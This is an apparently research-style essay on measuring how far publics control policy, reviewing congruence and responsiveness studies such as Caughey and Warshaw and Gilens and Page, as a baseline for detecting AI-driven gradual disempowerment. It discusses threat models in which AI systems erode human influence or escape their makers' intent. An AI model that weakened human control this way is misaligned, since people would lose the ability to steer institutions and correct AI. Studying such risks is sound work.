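# Historical baselines for measuring human control over governments, bureaucracies and markets

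## What does it mean to measure human control over a collective outcome?

Human control over a collective outcome is the degree to which that outcome would have been different had the people concerned wanted something different. The outcome can be a law, a tax rate, an agency's ruling or what a factory makes. Nobody can observe control directly, because we never see what would have happened if people had wanted something else. For about a century, social scientists have therefore used observable indicators of control, such as how often governments do what majorities want, how much officials decide for themselves, who directs firms, and whether people notice and correct what others do in their name. They built these indicators to judge democracies, bureaucracies and markets. The indicators might also serve as a baseline for testing the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that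 people will lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its functions, although there is no accepted measure of that loss.

The definition comes from older work on power. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and "commanding" every driver to keep to the right. The drivers do so, but nobody would credit him with power, since they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who waves the same drivers into a side street does have power over them. Dahl measured this difference as M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the chance of a response if the actor does something and p₂ is the chance if the actor does nothing. M is zero for the man on the corner. If a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99 in 100 chance once his professor threatens to fail him, M is 0.98.

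Control, as defined here, concerns what people want. This is broader than Dahl's measure, which concerns what an actor does, because a public sometimes gets what it wants without doing anything.

### What control is not

People can get the outcome they want without controlling it. The political theorist Brian Barry, whom Lukes and Haglund (2005) discuss in *Power and Luck*, called the chance of getting what you want without trying "luck", and the amount by which trying raises that chance "decisiveness". If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. Dahl faced the same problem when he tried to rank US senators by influence using only their recorded votes. He saw that a senator who guessed which side would win and voted with it would rank as the most influential, and he called this the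 problem of the chameleon.

Benefiting from an outcome is also different from controlling it. A well-cared-for child can gain a great deal from decisions it doesn't make, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an end state in which people stay numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful say over where civilisation goes. People can also keep formal authority after they lose control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the name of the King, who has next to no say in what it collects or where the money goes.

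Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) offer a rival definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They complain that writers on the loss of control to AI rarely explain what control is, and they define it as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. Like Dahl's example of the drivers, this excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway, such as the sunrise. They also insist that control always belongs to someone in particular, at some level, so one group can have it while another has lost it. Their definition adds the setting of goals. The counterfactual definition takes people's wants as given, so it is little help when the doubt is about where those wants came from.

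### Two governments that agree with the public

Suppose two governments each decide 100 yes-or-no issues and each ends up on the majority's side in 70 of them. Both countries then have 70 percent congruence, which is how often outcomes match what a majority wants, whatever the cause.

The first government does whatever the majority asks on 70 issues. On the other 30, treaties and court rulings prevent it from doing so, and its policy happens to be unpopular. The second government ignores public opinion, but its rulers grew up in the same towns and attended the same schools as everyone else, and they happen to agree with the public on 70 issues.

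Then the public changes its mind on 20 issues, 14 of them among the 70 where policy matched and 6 among the rest.

| | Matches before | Policies reversed | Matches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government that follows opinion | 70 | 14 | 76 |
| Government that happens to agree | 70 | 0 | 62 |

The first government reverses 14 policies and keeps all its matches. It also gains 6 by accident, because the public now agrees with what treaties and courts had already fixed. The second government does nothing, so it loses 14 matches and gains the same accidental 6. Control does not change in either country, since the first public gets its way on 14 of every 20 changes of mind and the second on none, both before and after. Congruence still rises in the first country, although no one there has gained influence, and falls in the second.

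### The linear form

Researchers usually write the relation between opinion and policy as a straight line:

policy = intercept + slope × opinion

The slope measures responsiveness, which is how much the amount of a policy, or its chance of adoption, changes when public support changes by one unit. The intercept is where policy would stand if opinion were at zero, and in practice it includes any persistent bias in the system. An error term covers everything else that affects policy, including budgets and luck.

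*“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation* (Matsusaka, 2025) gives an example of a government that responds fully to public opinion but never matches it. The minimum wage is $11 and citizens want $10. When they change their minds and want $11, the government raises the wage to $12. In the linear form, this government has a slope of 1 and an intercept of $1, so the wage is always $1 higher than citizens want. A government that ignored the change and kept the wage at $11 would have a slope of zero, but it would have perfect congruence until opinion changed again.

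Matsusaka also tested whether the two measures, congruence and responsiveness, are correlated in practice. For 33 American state laws that opponents later challenged in a referendum, he compared each legislator's vote with the vote of that legislator's own district on the same law. Of 4,192 legislators' votes, 66 percent matched the district majority, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin-flipping. The slope, which measures responsiveness, was 1.08, so one more percentage point of support in a district went with a 1.08-point higher chance of a yes vote. But when he computed both figures separately for each law and chamber, the slope did not predict congruence, and in some comparisons between groups of legislators, the group with the higher slope was less congruent. He concludes that responsiveness cannot stand in for congruence, and asks what it is supposed to capture instead. Control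 is a fair answer, since the slope is at least the right kind of quantity, one that concerns what happens to policy when opinion is different. The two concepts are confused often enough that a review of the field, *Two Sides of the Same Coin?*, aims mainly to distinguish them.

An estimated slope is still only a correlation, as the two imaginary governments show. Code yes as 1 and no as 0, and suppose that the majority wants yes on half the issues and that the matches fall evenly. Each government then adopts 70 percent of what the majority favours and 30 percent of what it opposes. A regression across the 100 issues on a single day gives both governments an intercept of 0.3 and a slope of 0.4. Because their single-day data are identical, no statistical refinement can tell them apart. Only the 20 changes of mind can, because the slope measured on those changes is 0.7 for the first government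 and zero for the second.

Policy can change along with public opinion even when the public doesn't control it. A foreign threat may lead voters and ministers to want a bigger army at the same time, with neither influencing the other, or the public may be following its leaders. Conversely, rulers don't always share voters' views by chance. If voters chose them for those views and would replace them if public opinion changed, the voters do have control, though it may take an election or so to have an effect.

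The sign of the slope matters as well. Dahl allowed for "negative power", as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the son reliably goes swimming instead. The father affects what his son does, but this is hardly control. In *Democratic control*, Pettit (2013) holds that popular control over the state requires people's influence to be effective and to push the state in a direction they find acceptable.

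### Steering an institution and being needed by it

People exercise explicit control when they vote, sue, buy or give orders to steer an outcome. They may also get their way because an institution depends on their work, taxes, service or purchases, and so has a reason to heed them without being told to. Lukes and Haglund give the example of business owners. A government's chances of re-election depend on investment and jobs, so politicians avoid upsetting investors who have made no threat and may not be thinking about politics. The political scientist Keith Dowding called such owners "systematically lucky". Lukes and Haglund reply that luck is a poor name for outcomes that suit the same group decade after decade.

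The counterfactual definition can settle the dispute, at least in principle. The owners have control if policy would change to suit them were they to want something else, whether or not they ever lobby. The same test applies to workers and taxpayers, and it distinguishes control from mere benefit. A ruler who needs healthy labourers will feed them whatever they think about it, but if they can also walk off the job, the ruler has to consider what they want. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* would count only what people can voluntarily determine, and by that standard dependence gives them power when they can withhold what the institution needs.

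*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) bases a forecast on this idea. Its premises are roughly as follows. Economies, states and cultures today broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees it. They do so because people control them through explicit acts such as voting and consumer choice, and because they need human labour and thought. AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes that need, and those who hold back from using it lose out to competitors. Explicit control then weakens too. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little reason to care whether its citizens are represented. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. The systems also interact, so companies that grow rich from AI can buy influence over the laws and attitudes that might have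 restrained them. In the forecast, humanity ends up unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" without any AI having tried to seize power.

The main weakness of this argument is that it describes a possible future. Kulveit and colleagues report no measured decline, and they concede that the role of dependence is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence". This reasonably explains why people overlook dependence, but it also means that nobody knows how much of institutions' present good behaviour is due to it and how much to law, elections or habit. States that drew their income from somewhere other than their people offer only partial evidence. The argument also moves from a premise about congruence, that systems satisfy people's preferences, to a conclusion about control, and evidence of congruence would not settle whether people have control.

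Another critical essay, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages may vanish but notes that some people will still own capital and receive the income from it. Its author expects power to concentrate in a few hands, and guesses that the disempowerment of everyone by AI systems that still do what their makers intend is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't. The essay also argues that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could leave people better off. That may well be true, but it bears more on people's welfare than on their control. Concentration of power complicates measurement, because an indicator that treats humans as a single group could hold steady while nearly all of them lost control.

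Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out organised resistance and conflict. This is slightly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure in one system spills into the others. But they do not estimate how strong the resistance would be, and the forecast depends on it. Another objection is that laws and institutions would still protect people who had lost their bargaining power. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which models a weak and a strong partner, replies that institutions can protect the weak partner by increasing the losses from conflict, but only while those losses stay large relative to what the strong partner can produce. If the law is to bind even when those losses are relatively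 small, its protection depends on whoever enforces it.

### What a usable baseline needs

A baseline is the level and normal variation of an indicator before the change one wants to detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal definition and that small losses may escape detection until people have already ceded authority. It suggests looking for these losses with long-run statistical tracking, which would require data precise enough to show small changes over long periods.

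The series has to be long, because opinion on most issues rarely reverses and two decades may include only a few governments and one or two recessions. It also has to measure the same thing throughout. Matsusaka points out that small changes in the wording of a poll question can shift the answers dramatically, so a change of wording halfway through a series can look like a change in public opinion.

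Researchers have to know how noisy the measure is, and the noise is larger than one might expect. In the example above, the first government followed 14 of 20 reversals. That rate of 70 percent has a standard error of about 10 points (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 20). A researcher would need around 350 independent reversals before a real fall from 70 to 60 percent, and as many after it, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 percent significance level. By comparison, Matsusaka's 33 laws come from referendums held over a quarter of a century.

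A rise in congruence also often does not mean more control. It may happen because the government has started to listen to the public, because the public has come to believe what the government tells it, or by accident, as when the first government went from 70 to 76.

Last, the indicator has to be sensitive to what AI changes. If AI systems framed the options and drafted the rulings but every minister and judge was still human, a count of human office-holders would stay at 100 percent. The slope of policy on opinion is a better indicator, but it would miss a change in how people come to want things, since a government can follow opinion faithfully while someone or something else shapes that opinion. The slope might also respond late. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, institutions' need for people could shrink for years while elections and courts carried on as before, so a baseline would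 have to track how much institutions depend on people separately from the acts by which people steer them.

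## How closely has government policy followed public opinion, and has that changed?

Pollsters began surveying representative samples of Americans in the mid-1930s, so the longest records comparing policy with public opinion cover about eighty years. Most of them are American. They differ on how closely policy matches opinion, partly because they measure different things, but the most thorough suggests that US state governments follow public opinion more closely now than they did before the 1970s.

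### Counting matches

Early researchers counted how often policy moved in the same direction as public opinion. For *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Page and Shapiro took 609 survey questions that American pollsters had asked more than once between 1935 and 1979. They found 357 cases in which opinion had shifted by six percentage points or more, and checked which way policy went. When policy changed, it moved with opinion in roughly two-thirds of cases. Agreement was most common for large, lasting shifts on issues in the news. It was least common where many people had answered "don't know", according to Stollwerk's review of this literature in *Redistribution and Representation* (2011). Page and Shapiro thought that opinion often caused policy to change, but they warned against concluding that American government was uniformly responsive.

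Their count covers what happened after public opinion changed, so it is loosely related to the slope. The political scientist Alan Monroe instead measured congruence, or how often policy matched majority opinion. Stollwerk reports that, across more than 500 questions, Monroe found a match 63 percent of the time in 1960–1979 and 55 percent in 1980–1993.

The 8-point fall in congruence is weak evidence of a real decline. If the questions were split evenly between the two periods, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.4 points, which makes the fall borderline. A bigger worry is that the mix of questions may have changed. Governments find it easier to leave a law alone than to change it, so a majority that wants no change should get its way more often. Suppose such majorities succeed 75 percent of the time in both periods, and majorities that want change succeed 45 percent of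 the time. If 60 percent of the questions pollsters asked in the first period had a majority for the status quo, and only a third did in the second, the change in questions alone would lower congruence from 63 to 55 percent.

A later national series shows the opposite trend. The political scientist Martin Gilens, who was mainly interested in differences between income groups, found that responsiveness was lowest in the mid-1960s and highest in 2001–2004. Yglesias, in *Holding Politicians Accountable*, objects that the mid-1960s produced Medicare, Medicaid and federal aid to education, whereas George W. Bush's first term was not a success, so if the series is right, responsiveness can't matter very much. This objection is about whether responsiveness is good for people, but a public can control a government that governs badly. The bigger problem for setting a baseline is that responsiveness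 rose from its lowest point to its highest in about forty years without AI, so normal variation seems to be large.

### A yearly score for the public mood

In *Dynamic Representation* (1995), James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson measured public opinion with "policy mood", a yearly index of how liberal the public is about government in general, instead of matching opinion to policy issue by issue. Pollsters often drop and revive questions, so the index relies on changes between years in which they asked the same question, and extracts the movement that many questions share. They also built separate yearly measures of how liberal the actions of the House, the Senate, the president and the Supreme Court were.

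All four institutions responded to public mood, though Stollwerk notes that they did so in different ways. Public opinion can change policy through elections that replace officials with others who hold different views, or through officials who see which way opinion is going and adjust before the next election. The second route matters for measuring control because a public can steer a government without removing anyone from office.

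A single country provides only one observation a year, and public mood changes direction only a few times in several decades, so almost anything else that rose and fell at the right times would fit the policy record as well as opinion does. Studying the fifty states gives many more observations. Erikson, Gerald Wright and John McIver had already done this in *Statehouse Democracy* (1993), pooling 122 national polls from 1976 to 1988 to get about 3,500 respondents in the average state. They found that states with more liberal residents have more liberal policies. But they had to combine thirteen years of polls into one figure per state, which cannot show whether policy moves when opinion does.

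### Eight decades in the American states

Caughey and Warshaw (2017), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, tracked public opinion and policy in each state from 1936 to 2014. They compared the answers of about 1.5 million people to more than 300 questions in nearly 1,000 polls with nearly 150 state policies. They analysed economic issues, such as taxes, benefits, labour law and environmental rules, separately from social ones, such as abortion, religion and the rights of women and gay people.

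Nobody asked the same questions in every state every year, so Caughey and Warshaw used a model that estimates how liberal someone has to be to give the liberal answer to each question. The model estimates this together with the public's position, which makes it possible to compare Ohio in 1950 with Ohio in 1990 even if the polls asked different questions. It first estimates opinion for groups of people within each state, using each year's estimate as the starting point for the next, which helps when polling data are sparse. It then weights the groups by their share of the state's population to give each state one economic and one social opinion score per year. A similar model turns the policies into yearly scores, so that a state with generous benefits and strong protection for unions, for example, scores as more liberal on economic policy.

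The opinion and policy scores have no natural units, so researchers cannot subtract one from the other. They can use the scores to see whether policy moves when opinion moves, but not whether the majority has got what it wants.

In its simplest form, the model that connects the two scores is:

policy this year = ρ × policy last year + β × opinion last year + state effect + year effect + error

Here ρ is persistence, the share of last year's policy position that carries over, and β is the short-run slope. The state effect removes permanent differences between states, so a state that has always been conservative in both opinion and policy doesn't count as evidence of responsiveness. The year effect removes whatever affects every state at once, such as a recession or a Supreme Court ruling. The model then tests whether policy later moved left by more in states where the public had moved left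 by more than elsewhere.

This method distinguishes governments that respond to public opinion from those that merely happen to agree with it far better than data from a single point in time can. It doesn't rule out local causes, such as a factory closure that changes the minds of voters and legislators together. It could also miss a general loss of control, because if every state government drifted away from its public by the same amount in the same year, the year effects would absorb the drift and β might not change.

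Caughey and Warshaw found that public opinion in the states predicts later changes in policy on both economic and social issues. The effect is stronger on social issues, perhaps partly because states have less discretion over economic policy. Changes of party control accounted for only a fraction of the effect. Most of it seems to come from officials who stay in office and are "adapting on the margins to changes in public opinion", as Caughey told MIT News in *People power*. Neither direct democracy nor campaign finance rules made a detectable difference to how closely policy followed opinion.

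Caughey and Warshaw also found that responsiveness rose over time, and was stronger after 1972 on both economic and social issues. The rise was larger outside the South, particularly on economic policy; before the 1970s, the South and the rest of the country had been about equally responsive. Caughey and Warshaw were puzzled that the end of poll taxes and the extension of voting rights in the South in the 1960s had so little visible effect on responsiveness. This is worrying for anyone hoping to use the slope as a warning sign. Those reforms were among the largest changes in who could control American government during the period, so if they did change control, the measure was not sensitive enough to detect it.

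Some of the rise may be due to better polling. Noise in an opinion score tends to flatten the estimated slope, and the early polls were fewer and cruder. Even recent state estimates can be noisy. When Stollwerk estimated the share of conservatives in each state from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, her figures correlated at only 0.55 with those from a survey of more than 80,000 people. So β could have risen as the data improved, even if governments behaved no differently.

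Polling probably doesn't explain the whole change, because the effect of party control on policy, which can be measured without polls, has also grown. *Dynamic Democracy* (2022), in which Caughey and Warshaw extended this work, estimates that the effect on economic policy since 1993 is double its size in earlier eras. They attribute this to polarisation. Conservative states once elected many Democrats, but a state's governing party now usually matches its ideology, and the parties pursue different policies in office. The Niskanen Center, introducing an interview with Warshaw in *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public*, says that changes in who holds power are only part of the cause and that officials still follow opinion between elections.

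Polarisation can steepen the slope between public opinion and state policy. If liberal states adopt policies that are too liberal even for their own residents, and conservative states adopt policies that are too conservative for theirs, policy has become more responsive to opinion but moved further from what people want. Researchers can't distinguish this from an improvement unless they measure opinion and policy in the same units.

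### How long opinion takes to reach policy

The model also shows how quickly a public gets its way. Let opinion in a state shift by one unit and stay there. Policy moves by β in the first year. In the second year it keeps ρβ of that movement and gains another β, and so on, so the total effect approaches

β × (1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = β ÷ (1 − ρ)

After n years, policy has covered a share 1 − ρⁿ of the distance to its eventual level. The slope β determines how far policy eventually goes, but the speed depends only on ρ. Caughey and Warshaw describe large shifts as the sum of small responses "over many years", which implies that ρ is close to 1. In that range, small differences in ρ change the speed a great deal. The values below are illustrations, not Caughey and Warshaw's estimates.

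| Persistence (ρ) | Long-run effect as a multiple of the first year's | Years to cover half the distance | Years to cover 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 45 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 34 | 114 |

Raising ρ from 0.95 to 0.98 more than doubles the time policy takes to cover half the distance, and ρ is hard to estimate that precisely. The economist Stephen Nickell showed in 1981 that models with a separate effect for each unit tend to underestimate persistence. With 78 yearly observations per state and a true ρ of 0.95, the estimate would be about 0.92 in the simplest case, which would imply that policy covers half the distance in 8 years when it takes 14.

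At a persistence of 0.95, policy moves only about a third of the way toward what the public now wants in eight years, which is two terms for most governors. Much of the policy change that follows a shift in opinion therefore comes after the officials who were in office at the time of the shift have left. This slow adjustment would also hide a loss of public influence. If state governments stopped responding to public opinion, most of the laws won by earlier publics would remain in force, and the states would still look fairly representative for years.

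### Responsive states with unpopular laws

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips examined whether each state has the policies that most of its people want. They estimated opinion in every state on 39 policies in areas including abortion, education, gambling and law enforcement. State policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, no better than chance, but they also found that policy was highly responsive to opinion.

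Policy can respond strongly to public opinion and still often differ from what the majority wants. *The democratic deficit on salient issues* (2018), by Hare and Monogan, found examples of this in a study of seven health and immigration issues. In 2014, majorities in all 50 states favoured medical marijuana. It was legal in 16 of the 18 states where support was highest, but in fewer than half of the states overall, so at most 8 of the other 32 allowed it. Support clearly made a big difference, yet most states still lacked the law their majorities favoured, as though a bare majority were not enough. In a linear model relating policy to opinion, this pattern appears as a steep slope with an intercept too low for policy to match the majority's view.

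Driving licences for undocumented immigrants show the reverse pattern. Majorities in all 50 states opposed them, but ten states granted them, and nine of those were among the 15 states where support was highest. The states that responded to relatively high support therefore went against majority opinion, while policy in the 40 states that did not grant licences matched it.

Delay also lowers congruence. Caughey gave MIT News the example of a majority that wants a $15 minimum wage when the minimum is $7. The match between policy and opinion then improves gradually. Pollsters mostly ask about disputed issues, where policy often has yet to catch up with opinion, and rarely about laws that everybody accepts. A rate of 50 percent therefore applies to contested issues, and congruence across everything a state does is presumably higher.

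The choice of issues probably also explains much of the difference between studies. In *Popular Control of Public Policy* (2010), Matsusaka found that 59 percent of policies matched the majority across 10 prominent issues in the 50 states. The figure was roughly 60 percent for the 72 issues in *Dynamic Democracy*. Because the studies cover different sets of issues, arranging their figures by date would give very weak evidence of a trend.

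Hare and Monogan avoided that problem by using the same wording on the same issues as Lax and Phillips. Across their seven issues, congruence rose from 42 percent in 2008 to 52 percent in 2014. But results on individual issues can still be hard to interpret. One question was whether a public insurance programme for children should cover a family of four that earns $60,000. A majority said yes in just one state in 2007 and in 32 states in 2014. Hare and Monogan think inflation is a likely reason, since $60,000 had become a more modest income. People may therefore have wanted the same thing in both years, even though their answers changed.

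Public opinion does seem to have shifted in favour of doctor-assisted suicide. The share of states with a majority in favour rose from 52 to 88 percent, but only five states allowed it in 2014. Policy could then match majority opinion in at most 11 states, the five that allowed it and the six where most people were still opposed. Congruence fell because opinion changed while most laws did not, much as it did for the imaginary government that ignored its public.

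The regressions are more encouraging. With controls for ideology, party and other influences, public opinion did not predict which states had which policy on these seven issues in either 2008 or 2014. But with 2008 policy added as a control, opinion did predict 2014 policy, so the states that changed their laws tended to change them in the direction their publics favoured. This is what we would expect if old laws persist and new ones follow public opinion, but two years and seven issues are too few to confirm that explanation.

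### Other countries and recent years

Results for Europe at a single point in time are broadly similar. Anne Rasmussen and colleagues found that policy there matched majority opinion 63 percent of the time, and *Responding to whom?* compares this with Lax and Phillips's finding of half the time. The two studies covered different issues, so the gap is weak evidence that Europeans have more control.

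Records over time are scarcer. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien compared government spending with the public's spending preferences in the United States, Britain and Canada. Stimson and two colleagues in France built a time series of French attitudes to policy. Neither record goes back as far as the American state data or covers dozens of governments under one constitution, as the state data do. That breadth allows Caughey and Warshaw to separate a state's own changes from national ones.

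According to the research summarized in *Issue representation*, the US Congress failed to represent majority opinion in roughly half of the policy areas it dealt with from 2006 to 2022, usually by blocking something popular. Individual members did better, voting with the majority in their own districts on most major issues. State politics shows the same gap. In Matsusaka's referendum data, 66 percent of legislators' votes matched district opinion, while in the studies he cites, about half of specific policies matched public opinion.

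Legislators' votes can match public opinion more often than policy does, because some popular bills never reach a vote and so don't appear in anyone's voting record. Others pass one chamber but fail in the second, or are vetoed. Roll-call votes are the easiest part of this record to collect year after year, but they would miss a loss of public control that happened because popular bills never reached a vote.

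## Whose opinions does policy follow?

Most measures of responsiveness treat the public as having a single opinion. A government could score well on them while listening only to its richer citizens, as long as everyone else usually agreed with those citizens. The best-known study of whether this happens in the United States concluded that average citizens have almost no influence of their own. Twelve years of debate have raised doubts about that estimate, but nobody has produced a reliable replacement.

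Martin Gilens and a team of assistants collected 1,779 poll questions asked between 1981 and 2002, each about whether Americans favoured a particular change in federal policy. He estimated support for each change among people with low, middle and fairly high incomes (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles), and searched news reports and government records to see whether the change took place within four years. He also recorded where 43 prominent interest groups and industries stood.

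Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), used these data to estimate the influence of average citizens, economic elites and interest groups, each with the other two held constant. People at the 50th percentile stood for the average citizen and people at the 90th for the elite. A single index summed up the interest groups:

index = ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups against + 1)

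A group that was only somewhat for or against a change counted as half a group. Because of the logarithms, the second group to join a side matters more than the eleventh.

| Inputs in the model | Average citizens | Affluent citizens | Interest groups | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens alone | 0.64 | | | 0.031 |
| Affluent citizens alone | | 0.81 | | 0.049 |
| Interest groups alone | | | 0.59 | 0.028 |
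| All three together | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.074 |

Each slope is roughly the change in a policy's chance of adoption as one input goes from its lowest value to its highest. On its own, the opinion of average citizens predicts policy quite well, with a slope of 0.64. When the model includes the other two inputs, that slope falls to 0.03, with a standard error of 0.08. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy.

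The preferences of the public, the affluent and interest groups together explain only 7.4 percent of the variation in policy outcomes, so even the affluent hardly dictate policy. Still, when the other two groups are neutral, the chance of adoption rises substantially with affluent support, from about 18 percent when a fifth of affluent people favour a change to about 45 percent when four-fifths do. Inertia hinders all three groups. Changes that 80 percent of the public wanted happened only about 43 percent of the time, and those that both the affluent and interest groups strongly favoured happened about 56 percent of the time.

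In Gilens and Page's account, average citizens often get their way even if the affluent have the influence, because the two income groups usually want the same things. Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University, argued in 2015 that this explains why the middle class doesn't revolt at the ballot box. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that a group's influence over policy is not the same as the match between policy and the group's preferences. This is the difference between control and congruence, but the reply only helps if researchers can use the data to distinguish influence from coincidence.

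### A slope that depends on a correction

In the raw data, the opinions of middle-income and affluent people have a correlation of 0.94. A regression separates the effects of two inputs using cases where they differ, and these two rarely differ by much. Without any correction, the model gives average citizens a slope of −0.93 and the affluent a slope of 1.66. The negative slope would mean that a policy's popularity with average citizens makes the government much less likely to adopt it, which Gilens and Page considered implausible.

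They blamed errors that the two groups' figures share. A slanted question can raise support in every income group at once, which makes the groups look more alike than they are. Gilens found 161 sets of questions in which pollsters had asked about the same proposal in different words within a year. The groups' opinions moved together more closely when he compared answers to the same wording than when he compared answers to different wordings, and he attributed the whole excess to shared error. The excess was 17 percent of the covariance between middle-income and affluent people's opinions. Removing it lowers the correlation from 0.94 to 0.78 (0.94 × 0.83), and the slopes become 0.03 and 0.76.

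Even a correlation of 0.78 is high. In 2015 Omar Bashir, a critic discussed in Elkjær and Klitgaard's systematic review *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2021), tested whether such a model could miss real influence. He generated artificial datasets with the same correlations as the corrected data but a true slope of about 0.4 for average citizens, then ran the regression on each one. In more than 20 percent of the trials, the estimated slope for average citizens was near zero.

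Gilens replied that correlated inputs make estimates less precise but don't bias them, and that his standard errors were small enough to distinguish 0.03 from 0.76. He also found two faults in the simulation. Bashir had built a continuous outcome and then converted it to yes or no, which by itself reduced the true slope from 0.41 to 0.30. Bashir had also kept only about 5 percent of his artificial datasets, those in which each input on its own predicted policy about as well as it does in the real data. The joint slopes in a regression depend only on those one-input results and the correlations between inputs, so the datasets he kept were bound to give joint slopes close to the real ones. When Gilens reran the simulation without either step, fewer than 1 percent of trials gave average citizens a slope near zero.

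Gilens seems to have won this exchange. But his rerun, like Bashir's original, takes the corrected correlation of 0.78 as given, and so does the standard error of 0.08. If the correction is wrong, neither the rerun nor the standard error is very reassuring.

Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that the correction is too large. Some of what Gilens counted as shared error must be ordinary sampling noise, and some must be real differences of opinion. One pair of questions was about companies that violate people's privacy. In every income group, support for laws that could put such companies out of business was 13 to 16 points lower than support for making the violations a crime. People at all incomes may have thought the harsher penalty went too far, but Gilens's method treats their agreement as error.

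The results depend heavily on the size and type of correction. In his supplement, Enns refitted Gilens and Page's model with a correction for random error, which adds noise to each group's figures separately, and then with both corrections at once.

| Correction | Average citizens | Affluent citizens | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.93 | 1.66 | 0.73 |
| Shared error (Gilens and Page) | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
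| Random error | 0.98 | −0.18 | 0.80 |
| Both | −10.02 | 11.14 | 1.12 |

Correcting for random error alone gives average citizens all the estimated influence and the affluent none. This estimate is no better than the original, because it addresses a different problem and doesn't correct for shared error. Applying both corrections produces absurd slopes.

The sums of the two income groups' slopes are much steadier than the individual slopes, because the data contain a fair amount of information about what happens when both groups like a policy more, but almost none about which group is responsible. The slope for interest groups also stays between 0.45 and 0.55 in the three corrected versions, because their positions have almost no correlation with the opinions of either income group.

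Enns also varied the assumed amount of shared error in an earlier model of Gilens's with three income groups, always below Gilens's own figure. In 12 percent of 3,744 combinations, low- or middle-income people had a positive and statistically significant influence. In another 44 percent, one of the groups had a significant negative influence, a kind of result Gilens considers implausible. Most combinations therefore don't support the original conclusion, although nobody knows which is closest to the truth.

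### How looking only at disagreements can mislead

Before his work with Page, Gilens handled the problem differently, by keeping only the policies on which two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Many later researchers copied this method. It seems sensible, since we can't tell whose opinions the government follows from policies that both groups like equally. When Gilens compared the poor and the affluent, 723 policies remained. Among these, support from the affluent predicted adoption, with a slope of 0.46 on a logarithmic scale, but support from the poor did not, with a slope of 0.02.

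Enns mainly argues that this selection creates Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two datasets weakens, vanishes or reverses in the combined data. For example, take six imaginary policies. The affluent are 20 points more favourable than the poor on three of them, and the poor are 20 points more favourable on the other three.

| Who favours it more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
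|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Affluent | 40% | 60% | 33% |
| Affluent | 60% | 80% | 36% |
| Poor | 40% | 20% | 22% |
| Poor | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| Poor | 80% | 60% | 28% |

Within each set of three policies, the chance of adoption is 3 percentage points higher for every extra 20 points of support from both groups. Policies that the affluent favour more than the poor do also start with a higher chance, for some other reason. When all six policies are combined and ordered from lowest to highest support among the poor, the average chance of adoption is 30, 27.5, 30.5 and 28 percent, and the fitted slope is exactly zero. When they are ordered by support among the affluent, the average chance rises from 22 to 27.5, 30.5 and 36 percent, and the slope is about 45 percent steeper than within either set.

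The paradox arises because the selection separates the two sets. Policies that the poor favour more must have over 10 percent support among the poor, and those they favour less must have under 90 percent. Policies with high support among the poor therefore tend to fall in the set with the lower chance of adoption, which cancels out the upward slope within each set. For the affluent, high support tends to go with the higher chance of adoption, so their slope looks steeper than it is. Gilens's data also contain more policies that the affluent favoured more than the poor did, which adds to the imbalance.

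Enns tested this explanation by simulating 1,000 datasets that resembled Gilens's, in which policies that the affluent favoured more were also more likely to be adopted. He gave the poor and the affluent the same influence, a slope of 0.164 each. When he kept only the policies with a preference gap, as Gilens had, the typical estimates were −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent. These are almost the same as Gilens's results, so Gilens's method would have made the government appear to ignore the poor even if it had listened to both groups equally.

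Giving each set its own intercept prevents a better starting chance from being mistaken for a steeper slope. In the real data, this changes the slope for the poor from 0.02 to 0.33 and the slope for the affluent from 0.46 to 0.31. The results are less clear for middle-income people, whose influence was the main subject of dispute. Only 322 policies show a gap between them and the affluent, and a separate intercept raises their slope from −0.01 to 0.25, which is not statistically significant.

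The same method has also produced odd findings about other groups. Researchers who applied it to men and women found that policy did not respond to women's opinions or even went against them, and Enns, applying it to political parties, found no significant response to Democrats or independents over two decades. With separate intercepts, all three groups have positive slopes. These results cast more doubt on the method than a single surprising result about income would.

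Enns shows that the corrected slopes of 0.33 and 0.31 don't imply that the government responds about equally to the poor and the affluent. He simulated three worlds and matched the policies in each before analysing it, so that both sets covered the same range of support. Matching removes the paradox in much the same way as a separate intercept does.

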